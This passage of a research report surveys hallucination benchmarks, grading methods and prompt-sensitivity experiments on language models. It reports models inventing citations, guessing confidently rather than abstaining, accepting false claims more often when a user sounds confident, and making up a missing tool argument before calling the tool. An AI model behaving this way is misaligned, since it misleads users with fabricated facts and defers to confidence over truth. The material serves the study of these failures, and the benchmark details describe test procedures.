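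Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but don't specify a penalty, so they are only a vague form of open rubric. A grading model then puts each reply in one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

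Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and N their total. The benchmark reports three figures:

accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Each wrong answer subtracts one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

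Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the error rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since it does not answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. Even at the low end of that range, Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains.

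The table shows outcomes per 100 questions for Fable 5.2 and for three models from the November 2025 launch. The numbers of wrong answers, the two negative net scores and Fable's hallucination rate were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 4.8 |
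| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

At the launch of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of the 36 models. Only three scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate and abstained often, but it answered so few questions correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones.

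The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, and most of that gain seems to come from greater knowledge. Wrong answers fell from 31 to 12 per 100 questions between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, but the hallucination rate did not fall. The newer model lacks the answer to fewer questions, but it is no better at abstaining on those.

The two versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that models had come to answer too reliably and 600 that it had already made public. It also corrected some ambiguous or wrong questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the progress.

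Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. Of every 100 questions it doesn't get right, it answers 4 wrongly and leaves 96 unanswered or partly answered. Its wrong answers make up at most 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share, but its accuracy must be lower than Fable's. Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, in three different settings, and the lowest of them is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and a net score of 64 or less can be right on no more than about 66% of questions. If Gemini were right on half, it would be wrong on 2% and its net score would be 48. A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. The third-lowest, 8%, for example, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests that it has 1.7 billion parameters.

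The denominator can also make the hallucination rate rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one more question in every hundred, always one on which it had abstained. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but there would be 20 questions it did not answer correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The extra knowledge would add 0.10 points to the index through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate, so the model's index score would fall slightly. The error rate and the net score do not have this problem.

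Jackson and colleagues list several limits of their work. All the questions are in English, many of the sources come from the US and UK, and questions written by GPT-5 may favor related models. Giving short answers from memory is also only a small part of what people use models for.

### Long answers checked claim by claim

To grade a long answer, researchers usually split it into small factual claims and check each one. OpenAI did this in the GPT-5 system card, which describes the tests it ran before release. Without web browsing, gpt-5-thinking had hallucination rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two halves of LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, and 3.7% on FActScore, a similar benchmark. With browsing, the rates fell to 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, respectively. Across the seven models tested, rates on FActScore without browsing ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%.

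Fan and colleagues argue that such rates are low partly because the topics are well documented on the web. They also criticise LongFact's standard grader, SAFE, which reads search-result snippets rather than full pages. It can mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

HalluHard is a benchmark with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and a language model wrote 50 more in the style of past California bar exams. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts, half from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with over 1,000. It also wrote the medical questions from published guidelines. Experts in each field reviewed all the questions. After each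 opening question, another language model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question asks for citations.

The judge, also built on GPT-5-mini, takes five claims from each answer, searches for evidence in up to five rounds, and reads full texts, including PDFs. It checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, it counts the claim as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA avoids questions whose answers change.

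Programmers rarely cite sources for code, so for coding questions the judge looks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`. A single fault makes the whole response count as a hallucination. The table gives the rates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 47 | 87 | 84 | 41 | 65 |
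| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

A true claim with the wrong citation also fails, so a rate of 84% does not mean that 84% of the claims are false. A model without search has to recall both the citation and the contents of the source. The average also mixes two denominators, since the first three columns give shares of claims and the coding column gives shares of whole responses.

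Search removed most of the invented references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported content was more persistent, at 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking even with search. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models cited papers they could not read because they could not open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic sources. Claude's lower rate of unsupported content may therefore come partly from citing sources that are easier to read, which researchers would not always prefer.

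Search had a less consistent effect in law and coding. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose by 2 points in law and Opus 4.5's by 3 in coding, but both changes could be due to chance, since each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses.

Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the domains that require citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as a conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Each model's input includes its earlier answers. In coding the rate fell instead, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

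The models in the February 2026 paper are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 series. Today's hallucination rates are probably lower, because newer and larger models did better within each family, and the average rate without thinking fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. A benchmark of this kind also doesn't measure how many hallucinations a reader encounters. Taking five claims from every answer stops a model from lowering its rate with a few safe statements, but at a 30% rate, an answer with 20 claims contains about six hallucinations, while one with five claims contains one or two.

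### Answers that must stay within a document

Many workplace tasks require a model to use facts it has been given. FACTS Grounding, one of a group of Google benchmarks, gives a model a long document and a request to answer from that document alone. LLM judges check that the reply addresses the request and that the document supports the reply's claims. Without the first check, a model could get full marks by copying one sentence from the document. Google's own model led the FACTS leaderboard when Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reviewed it. That is a reason for caution, though Google keeps some of the questions private and accepts models from other companies.

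Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, runs a leaderboard of models that summarise documents. A trained classifier estimates whether each summary is consistent with its source. Vectara has replaced the original documents with a larger and harder set, intended to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model can therefore have a higher rate of inconsistent summaries on the new leaderboard than on the old one.

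Neither design penalises a model for repeating an error in the document. A summary can also leave out a crucial exception and still contain only supported statements.

Harvey LAB-AA is closer to professional work, and it does test for omissions. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, wrote 120 private tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. In each task, an agent receives a closed set of client documents, which Harvey says can include case files, templates and emails, and must produce a finished piece of legal work. In a published example, the agent must report which contracts in a company sale restrict a change of control. Three LLM judges from different developers mark the work against criteria written by experts.

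In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis and Harvey added a check of every piece of work against the source documents. They did so because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found hallucination to be a main factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. An error is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. A task with a material hallucination scores zero, and any other task scores the share of the three judges who found every criterion satisfied. These are some of the results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, all for models at their maximum setting:

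| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Over 120 tasks, a rate of 0.03 material hallucinations per task comes to about four in total, 0.75 comes to 90, and 1.68 comes to about 200. Among the top 15 entries, Muse Spark 1.3 had the most material hallucinations but also passed the largest share of criteria, so it would have ranked first on criteria alone. The OpenAI models' results show that a long piece of legal work can be nearly free of material hallucinations. Their low final scores must come mostly from missed criteria, because at 0.03 hallucinations per task, the hallucination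 check can have zeroed at most about four tasks.

Because the count is per task, a longer report gives a model more chances to make an error. The score also excludes minor hallucinations, errors that the judges thought unlikely to affect the legal interpretation.

### Faulty answers, faulty graders and hard questions

A benchmark's own mistakes matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers in AA-Omniscience were faulty, as in SimpleQA, up to 3 of the 12 Fable 5.2 answers marked wrong per 100 questions could be right.

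Selecting hard questions can make this worse. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a faulty reference answer, and good models correctly answer 800 of the other 970. A developer who removes the questions that models get right keeps 170 sound questions and probably all 30 faulty ones, because a correct answer never matches a faulty reference. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 15%. Artificial Analysis filtered its questions for ambiguity and corrected some of them for version 1.1, so the share in its benchmark may be far lower, but removing saturated questions tends to raise it.

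Graders also make mistakes, and the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published contradict themselves. One rule accepts "100.2 million" when the reference is "100 million", because the number is correct to the last significant figure of the reference. A later example marks "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28, because it gives more detail than necessary. Another example accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. The effect on the averages is probably small, but the grading model has to resolve these conflicts by itself. The team chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its grades matched human grading better than those of three other models. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead.

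Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than comparing two short answers. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about content. The automatic judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9% of the content judgements, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, and on 97.0% of the judgements about references. If all the judge's disagreements about content went in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could be off by about 12 points. With so few claims, the 87.9% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and nobody has shown that it holds for law or medicine.

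In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers that were either obscure or entirely made up. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the real but obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure items leave some traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while invented ones leave none. A benchmark full of invented items would make models look more cautious than they are with the rare facts that professionals ask about.

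All these rates come from questions that researchers chose for their difficulty. Fable 5.2's 12% error rate on AA-Omniscience is a poor estimate of its error rate on a company's routine requests, which could be much lower. The benchmark rate is more useful for comparing models on the same questions.

### Why rankings differ

Knowing facts and staying within a document are different abilities. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* scores 37 models of the GPT-5 generation on each, out of 100. OpenAI's o3 tied for first on faithfulness to the prompt, with 100, but tied for fourteenth on facts, with 49. A thinking version of Claude 4 Opus scored highest on facts, with 73, and got 92 on faithfulness. The faithfulness score also covers ignored instructions and formatting errors, so it measures more than unsupported claims.

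The leading models of late 2026 show a similar split. Fable 5.2 has the best net score on AA-Omniscience, where it must rely on memory. On the legal tasks, where the documents contain the facts, it had the third-highest number of material hallucinations among the top 15 entries, over ten times as many per task as GPT-6.2 Astra. Its AA-Omniscience score is therefore a poor guide for an operator choosing a model to summarise contracts.

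A new version of a test can also change the ranking. In July 2026, before the hallucination check existed, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 14.2% of tasks fully passed, almost twice the share of the next model. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, is thirteenth on version 1.1. The check is one reason, but Harvey also revised the tasks, three judges replaced a single Gemini model, and strong competitors appeared.

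The last cause is the number of points a scoring rule deducts for an error. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one. If Gemini 4 Carbon were right on 50 of 100 questions and wrong on 2, Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong, would stay ahead as long as the penalty was below 2.9 points. At nine points, the penalty that matches a 90% confidence threshold, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon 32. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if its instructions stated that penalty, but the four models in the open-rubric experiment did not adjust enough when their instructions stated the penalty.

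## Experiments that reword or reformat the prompt

Benchmarks usually ask a model each question in one wording, although users would ask it in many. Rewording experiments ask the same questions in several wordings and compare the answers. Their results can look contradictory, in large part because research teams graded the answers differently and chose different measures of sensitivity. In one study, changing a punctuation mark moved GPT-4o's score on a multiple-choice exam by 46 points. In another, a much smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of half a percentage point across 12 prompts.

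### Keeping the task fixed

A benchmark prompt consists of a question and a template around it. The template contains the instructions, the labels of the answer options, any worked examples and the required answer format. Researchers can change only the template, for instance by labelling the options "(1)" instead of "A:". They can also paraphrase the question or add typos. They then run the model on every version, usually with random sampling switched off.

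A reworded prompt has to mean the same as the original, which is hard to guarantee. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is a nightclub. If a rewording changes the task, a different answer may be correct.

A model's outputs also vary when the prompt stays the same, so a fair experiment needs a baseline for that variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) measured this baseline for LLM judges by running each judge five times on identical prompts. Agreement between runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.89 at near-zero temperature and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Rewording the judges' instructions at near-zero temperature gave a similar kappa of 0.40. Researchers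 who leave sampling on could therefore mistake random variation for an effect of wording.

### Measures of prompt sensitivity

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread, the score under the best prompt minus the score under the worst. It shows how much the choice of prompt could mislead a reader of the benchmark, but it depends on only two prompts and cannot shrink as researchers try more. The standard deviation of the scores uses all the prompts, so one bad prompt among thirty affects it much less.

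Rank correlation measures whether different prompts put models in the same order. For K models, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's rank under one prompt and its rank under another. With four models, swapping the top two gives 0.8 and reversing the whole order gives −1. Researchers average ρ over all pairs of prompts.

None of these measures shows whether a model gets the same questions right under each prompt. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings. The spread is zero whether those are the same 60 questions or the two sets have only 20 in common. Agreement on individual questions distinguishes these cases, and one way to measure it is the share of questions with the same outcome under every prompt. This share can fall but not rise as prompts are added, so a result from 12 prompts is not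 comparable with one from 3.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that needs no answer key. Take N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and the model's responses to them, y₁ to y_N. The sensitivity on this set is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|,

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ. Each term asks how much the probability of a response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. POSIX is the average of ψ over a dataset. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means that the probability per token typically changes by a factor of two. The index can register changes that accuracy misses, such as a move from one wrong answer to another. It can also be high when every response is identical, if the model's confidence in that response varies, so a high value doesn't prove that users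 get conflicting answers.

### Early results

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that tries many prompt templates for a task and reports the spread in scores. The templates differed only in layout, yet the spread reached 76 points on some tasks. In a larger 2024 study, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million instances in all. Rewording the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking, and the team called for benchmarks to use several prompts instead of one.

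Chatterjee and colleagues then compared the effects of typing errors, template changes and paraphrases. They made 20 versions of each prompt for each kind of change and gave them to eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, changing the template had the largest effect, with POSIX values of 0.81 to 1.67. Paraphrasing gave values below 0.2 for all but one model. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for every model family except OLMo.

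Instruction tuning did not reliably reduce sensitivity. On MMLU, the chat version of Llama-2-7B was less sensitive to templates than the pretrained version (0.81 against 1.12). But it was more sensitive to paraphrased open-ended requests (0.66 against 0.25), so the probability per token typically changed by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 1.3. Adding one worked example to the prompt usually lowered sensitivity. On MMLU, the pretrained Mistral-7B's sensitivity to templates fell from 1.22 to 0.20, but the instruction-tuned version's fell only from 1.46 to 1.39.

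### Changing a single character

Anyone who puts worked examples in a prompt must also choose how to separate them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including a comma, a hash sign and a line break, and changed nothing else. The table shows the gap between the best and worst separators, in percentage points, for four instruction-tuned models. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge.

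| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The larger Llama was as sensitive as the smaller one on average, and the effect depended heavily on the benchmark. The choice of separator also changed the models' ranking. On MMLU, Qwen beat Gemma 65.0% to 60.2% with an exclamation mark between examples, but Gemma beat Qwen 49.2% to 41.5% with a hash sign. Su and colleagues say the right separator can put any model in the lead. Their detailed MMLU scores support a weaker claim, since Llama-3.1-8B trails at least one of Qwen and Gemma with all 30 separators.

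GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" as the separator to 33.0% with "?". Most of this spread came from the question mark and the colon. Every other separator gave at least 61%, so without those two the spread would be 18 points instead of 46. The standard deviation over all 30 separators was 8.8 points.

Naming the separator in the prompt raised the average score in every case the team reported, by as much as 28 points for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA. It did not always make scores more consistent across separators. On that benchmark, the spread fell from 40 to 18 points for Llama-3.1-70B but rose from 29 to 46 for Llama-3.1-8B, because scores improved far more with some separators than with others.

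### How much of the effect comes from grading

The study scored the open models by log-likelihood, so they did not have to write out an answer. In this common method for multiple-choice questions, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer. If a prompt leads the model to begin with "The correct option is", the probability of an immediate "B" may be a poor guide to the answer it was going to give. GPT-4o's interface did not provide the probabilities, so Su and colleagues used a text filter that searched its replies for a letter. Their first filter misread replies, so they wrote another. GPT-4o's score of 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, could mean that the question marks made GPT-4o less accurate or that the new filter also missed some answers.

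Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid grading produces most of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each, and compared rigid grading with an LLM judge. Given the question and the reference answer, the judge decided whether the model's reply matched the reference in meaning. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 under log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 under the judge. Average accuracy was also higher under the judge, as one would expect if rigid grading had marked right answers wrong.

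The next table shows the average rank correlation between templates under each kind of grading. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the first three benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini for the others.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid grading | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same outcome under all 12 templates, human grading |
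|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not tested | 0.81 | 88% |

MATH is a useful control because its rigid grader uses algebra software to recognise equivalent answers. This grader's rankings are as stable as the judge's, so the problem lies with graders that recognise too few forms of a right answer, and a carefully built program can be good enough.

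Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge in the separator experiment and 83% in the experiment with the LLM judge, while Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% and 90%. Even with the best separators, the two models reached only 48% and 70%. The studies differed in their prompts as well as their grading, so grading may not explain the whole gap, but the choice of test procedure clearly mattered more than the choice of separator. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) adds that log-likelihood scores depend on how the answer options are phrased. It proposes scoring each option by its best paraphrase, which narrowed the gaps between versions of a benchmark by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC tests.

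LLM judges are themselves sensitive to wording, but this cannot account for the drop in variation that Hua and colleagues found, because they kept the judge's instructions fixed on each benchmark while they varied the template. A second judge also gave accuracies within one point of the first. Subasic and colleagues tested judges' sensitivity by giving five models several versions of the same grading instructions. When the models rated an answer's correctness from 1 to 5, kappa between the versions averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for one model to 0.85 for another. People given the reworded instructions reached 0.80 across the tasks they were given. The 1-to-5 scale makes the judges look worse than a right-or-wrong decision might, because a 4 and a 5 count as disagreement.

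Rigid grading is still a realistic test of some workflows. If a program files insurance claims by extracting a letter from a model's reply, it can misfile a claim even when a human would have understood the reply. An operator can fix this by improving the program or requiring a fixed output format, but changes in the answer itself are harder to fix.

Those changes show up in the human check. Hua and colleagues conclude from its figures that templates have minimal effect on correctness, which is reasonable for ARC-Challenge and SimpleQA. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the outcome changed at least once across the 12 templates on 24 of the 50 questions. Because the sample is small, the 52% is uncertain by about 14 points either way. It also makes the results seem less consistent than they are, since a question counts as changed even if 11 of the 12 templates agree. Kappa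 between templates was 0.67. As chance agreement on right-or-wrong outcomes is at least 50%, two templates picked at random would give different outcomes on at most (1 − 0.67) × 0.5, or about 16%, of the questions, which is still a lot for an operator who has to choose one template.

### Stable averages and changing answers

On MATH, the ranking of models hardly changed between templates, but nearly a third of the sampled questions changed outcome. Gains and losses can cancel out, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. The table below shows that case and four others from Faghih and colleagues, who tested 13 models. It compares the result with the original wording to the most common outcome across all wordings.

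| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions whose most common outcome differs from the original | Questions with more than one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | −1.2 | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 0.0 | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |

GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, on which an answer can only be right or wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH-500 stayed the same, so half of the 9.7% of answers that changed must have gone from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. On the two factual benchmarks, some of the changes were from a wrong answer to an abstention or the reverse.

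Within the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. But GPT-4.1, which got 94% of the GSM8K problems right in their original wording, still gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 15% of them. POSIX and the separator study did not find that larger models were more consistent, possibly because they covered fewer sizes and relied on probabilities instead of finished answers.

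### Open-ended requests

Most requests people make of a model have no answer key. The largest recent study, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), covers such requests. It used 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code or stories, plus ten model-written versions of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts. One model, Qwen-plus, responded to all of them, and a judge built on Grok-4-fast scored the 11 responses to each instruction from 1 to 100.

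Instructions with higher average scores also had less variable scores across their 11 versions. In a linear fit that accounted for 70% of the variance, a standard deviation 10 points higher corresponded to an average about 11 points lower. Xie and colleagues call this relation a scaling law, but part of it is arithmetic, because a few failed responses among 11 both lower the average and raise the standard deviation.

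The study probably overstates how much wording matters. Two of the ten versions add irrelevant background, such as historical trivia, and two make the request vaguer with words like "roughly". Making a request vaguer changes its meaning, so a good response to it may deserve a lower score against the original instruction. The grading instructions also required the judge to use the whole scale and give different scores to responses that differed even slightly. A judge that follows them will score 11 almost equally good responses differently.

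The practical finding is more convincing. Prompts that used technical terms for the subject and gave exact instructions were associated with steadier results. The team then rewrote requests to follow that pattern, for example changing "fix the code" to "debug the implementation based on syntax standards". For code, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77 to 83. The standard deviation fell in all six kinds of task tested, but the average dropped from 79 to 73 in creative writing and from 83 to 81 on health questions.

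Some of the improvement came from adding requirements to the prompt. In one example, the original prompt is for a Python function that sorts a list, and the rewritten version names the QuickSort algorithm. Naming an algorithm rules out other correct solutions, so it makes the responses more alike. The operator of a fixed workflow can still use this method because they know which solution they want. It helps less with messages from customers, who choose their own words.

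### Tests on models of 2026

The large studies of factual questions used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have been tested mainly in smaller checks within papers on other subjects, with mixed results.

*AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine a creature on another planet and scores how novel the creature is. It tested a baseline prompt and five rewordings with small changes, such as "picture" for "imagine" or "organism" for "creature". Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 3.8 and 6.6 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.1 and 5.1. Among four models, Claude, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first, depending on the prompt. Each model gave only ten responses per rewording, so chance could explain some of the variation. The task also has no correct answer, so the results don't show whether rewording a prompt makes models less accurate.

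*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found much more stability. In its prompts, a model must decide whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Another model rewrote 285 of these prompts under strict instructions to keep every number, physical state and option, and the experiment used the 262 rewrites that two judges both approved. Across four models, the share of decisions that put the living being first did not shift reliably. This is an average, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out here as well.

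The pathology study *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* paraphrased its questions and also varied the sentence that introduces them. Varying only this sentence changed a quarter of the answers from SlideChat, the most stable of the four systems tested. For another system, Qwen3-VL, a one-line description of the role it should play changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

### Wording that raises the rate of false answers

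Rewording a prompt can make a model state more falsehoods without changing its accuracy, if wrong answers replace abstentions or corrections. The testing company Giskard looked for such effects in 17 models, in English, French and Spanish, using a benchmark called *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025). Three LLM judges graded each answer by majority vote.

One test varied the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives before the user's message. Some versions were neutral and others asked for brevity, such as "Answer this question in a few words". The team wrote several of each kind so the result would not depend on one phrase. Many of the questions were based on satire or internet jokes, such as one asking which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. One model replied that Italy would do so under a confidential agreement called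 the "Colère" plan. Requests for brevity reduced the models' resistance to such misinformation by up to 20%, and the effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 17 models.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal takes more words than a short answer allows. The example fits this explanation, since "Italy" is one word and a full correction takes several sentences. But "No such plan exists" is only four words, so brevity does not force a model to accept a false premise. A request for brevity may instead make the model more likely to supply the detail the question asks for. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, it is relevant to operators, who commonly ask for short answers to save time and money.

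Another test varied the user's tone by introducing the same doubtful claim with "Could it be true that..." or "I firmly believe that...". Models were up to 15% less likely to reject false claims when the user sounded more confident, and the effect was significant in 10 models. A request for brevity changes the task, but the user's confidence has no bearing on whether a claim is true, so tone is the clearer case of prompt sensitivity producing hallucinations. Dora reports that Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models resisted the effect, and takes this as a sign that training can reduce it.

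*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) extended the tests to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found that they resisted hallucination little or no better than models 18 months older. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but not those hidden in a leading question. The update gives no new figures on the effect of brevity, so the size of that effect in current models is uncertain.

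Wording meant to help can also increase false answers. Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, hoping that one of the paraphrases would elicit knowledge that the original wording did not. They report that six of the seven gave more correct answers. The table also shows how wrong answers changed in four of the models, as percentages of all questions.

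| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

With paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 3 more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions. For this model and Qwen3 8B, paraphrasing mostly turned abstentions into wrong guesses. GPT-4o was the only one of the seven models that became less accurate, and also the only one that gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-4.1 had a small but real gain. An operator who tested these prompts on accuracy alone would choose the new one for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reject it for GPT-4o. Both choices would be mistakes if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good.

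Phare tests tool use by giving a model a request and the description of a tool, such as a function that needs a first name, a surname and an age. The researchers added irrelevant details to the request, asked for values in other units, or left out something the tool required. All of these changes lowered the share of correct calls, and omissions lowered it most. If the user had not given an age, models tended to make one up and call the tool anyway.

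## Experiments that change the training

To find out which part of the training produced a fault, researchers train copies of one model in different ways and compare the results. Benchmarks and rewording experiments can't show this because they measure finished models. Few people outside the leading companies can retrain a frontier model, so most training experiments use open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the training of these models has made them guess more or less often, forget facts, and depend less on how a request is worded.

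### Teaching a model new facts

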